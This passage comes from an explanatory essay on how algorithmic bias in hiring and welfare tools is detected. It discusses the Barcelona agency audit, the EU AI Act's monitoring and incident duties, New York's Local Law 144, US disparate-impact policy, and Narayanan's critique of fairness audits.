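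Some of the smaller findings are weak. Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded none of its 285 non-binary candidates to an employer. But it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate you would expect only one or two of the 285 to be forwarded. The paper also gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% for the 242 candidates from outside the EU, which can't be right as printed, because a single person would be 0.4% of that group.

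The overall gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same period, which alone would have cut the gap to a little over three points, so women's relative position also improved. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor such figures continuously, with help from independent evaluators if necessary. The conclusion fits the data, though Galdón-Clavell's employer, Eticas, is an auditing company.

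### Which laws would a slow harm trigger?

The EU's AI Act classes software used for hiring or for deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for such systems, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses like these and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company selling hiring software in December 2026 therefore does not yet have to meet the duties on monitoring and incidents.

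Under Article 72, the seller will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance as long as it is in use. This duty applies even without a complaint or an accident, so it is the part of the Act most likely to reveal a slow harm. But a seller that tracks only overall accuracy could miss harm to a particular group. Galdón-Clavell points out that the seller may also lack the necessary data, because the employer or agency holds the records of who applied and who was shortlisted.

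Article 73 requires sellers to report "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. The seller must generally report once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning of it.

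That deadline works when a patient dies on a particular day, but not when a hiring tool shortlists slightly fewer women each year, because that harm has no single date. The reporting duty begins only after somebody has found the pattern, linked it to the tool and concluded that it breaks the law, and by then the hardest part of the search is over. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, found that AI policy as a whole also tends to target acute risks more than harms spread across society.

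The July amendment removed one obstacle to looking for harm. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, but the AI Act already let sellers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to sellers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

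This permission came into force in July, well before the high-risk duties. It changes nothing for an organisation that would rather not know. Under the old safeguards, which still apply, organisations have to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and they can't pass it to anyone else. Both rules protect people's privacy, but they make it harder to track a gap over ten years or to let an outsider check the result.

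Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent audit within the past year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't cover age, so it would not have prompted anyone to ask why Barcelona had no candidates over 55.

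Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of this kind would have cleared the Barcelona agency. It probably would have if the auditor had looked only at who got hired. But in 2017, about 18% of candidates were shortlisted and women's rate was 6.5 points below men's, so an audit of shortlisting that year would have found an impact ratio of roughly 0.7 for women. A yearly audit can therefore detect a large gap if it measures the right stage and does not pool different jobs. It could miss a gap that develops between audits or is confined to mid-salary jobs.

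Few employers appear to have published an audit. Galdón-Clavell cites a study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 5% of them. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above the four-fifths line. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, so this figure doesn't show that 96% of hiring tools are fair. The missing reports also don't show that the other 95% of employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether those employers use a tool that the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues later reviewed 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

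"Disparate impact" is the US legal idea that best fits a slow statistical harm. It covers rules that are neutral on paper but put one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, and it doesn't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Federal agencies have largely stopped using it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which gave such cases low priority and required the attorney general and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to review those already under way. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unequal effects in programmes that receive federal money.

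Workers can still sue over disparate impact in employment, because the Civil Rights Act bans it and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But a rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, and needs figures on thousands of other people to show a pattern. A federal investigator could have demanded those figures before anyone went to court.

### Are algorithms easier to check than people?

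Some people see algorithms as a way to make discrimination easier to prove. Researchers can send a model the same case a thousand times and change one word, whereas a caseworker may not know why an application looked suspicious and can't judge it afresh under a different name. A single model also makes decisions that would otherwise be spread among hundreds of officials. Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist critical of this whole field, agrees in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias is relatively easy to measure in a centralised automated system.

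Amsterdam's experience supports this view. Caseworkers had screened applications for years, but the city measured their bias only when it was building a model to compare with them. Berkers, a data scientist who had worked for the city, described the return to the old process as "a bit like no decision". The Pulitzer Center also quotes Chen, an ethics consultant, who asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

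Audits depend on access, however. Uber's algorithm left a detailed record of every trip, but drivers could not see their own share of a fare until they made a legal request, and nobody could see the pattern until 258 of them pooled their data. In Barcelona, the search software was a commercial secret even to the agency that relied on it. If an employer refuses to let anyone run test cases through its model, the model's decisions are no easier to examine than a manager's.

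Outsiders can sometimes study human decisions too. Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented job applications needed no help from employers, and the New York bail studies used court files. Most real systems also combine software with people, so a test of the software alone can miss harm. Narayanan describes how risk scores introduced in Kentucky's courts benefited white defendants more than Black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties responded differently to the scores.

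Algorithms have an advantage here, but only when someone outside the organisation, or someone inside with a reason to look, can get records of the inputs, decisions and outcomes. A law requiring organisations to keep and share these records would help with human decisions as well.

### Does a fair algorithm make much difference?

Narayanan's main objection is that audits examine the wrong thing. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Those outcomes depend on the whole organisation, including the rule the software serves, the staff who act on it and whether anybody will hear an appeal.

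Narayanan gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal courts. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and years of research on that gap followed. Even if there had been no gap, courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they might commit, and an audit of error rates provides no evidence about whether they should.

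Hiring tools are a second example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed independent checks of whether its tool predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. A tool that scored people at random would pass a bias test, even though candidates would still have to perform for it. Employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres. An audit of one tool can't detect this inequality because everyone in the data has applied for the same kind of job.

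Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors who arrive after an organisation has chosen what to predict may certify an unequal policy. They still consider audits necessary, and want them to cover who chose the goal and what the alternatives were.

Defenders of audits can point to harms that only audits exposed, such as the bias in the health-cost algorithm. No individual Uber driver could have discovered that the company took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. Raman and colleagues add that audits of predictive policing led some police forces to suspend or substantially change their systems.

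Narayanan accepts part of this. The essay credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for a few cases in which companies or governments fixed or dropped a discriminatory system, including a CV screener that Amazon scrapped and a British police risk tool. Narayanan also concedes that nobody has shown whether small fixes delay larger reforms, but argues that such successes are rare because most of the harm has other causes. In welfare fraud cases, for instance, people often had no way to appeal against an accusation based on bad data.

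In the Dutch benefits scandal, even a perfectly fair risk model would have left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place. The health-cost algorithm better supports the case for audits, because changing what it predicted removed most of the measured gap.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an audit. Narayanan wants researchers to study how an entire organisation makes decisions, and to compare changes to the algorithm with simpler options such as giving help to more people. The Barcelona audit partly did this by including the analysts and their searches. In Amsterdam, council member IJmker asked whether the city should have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart, an outside adviser to the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.
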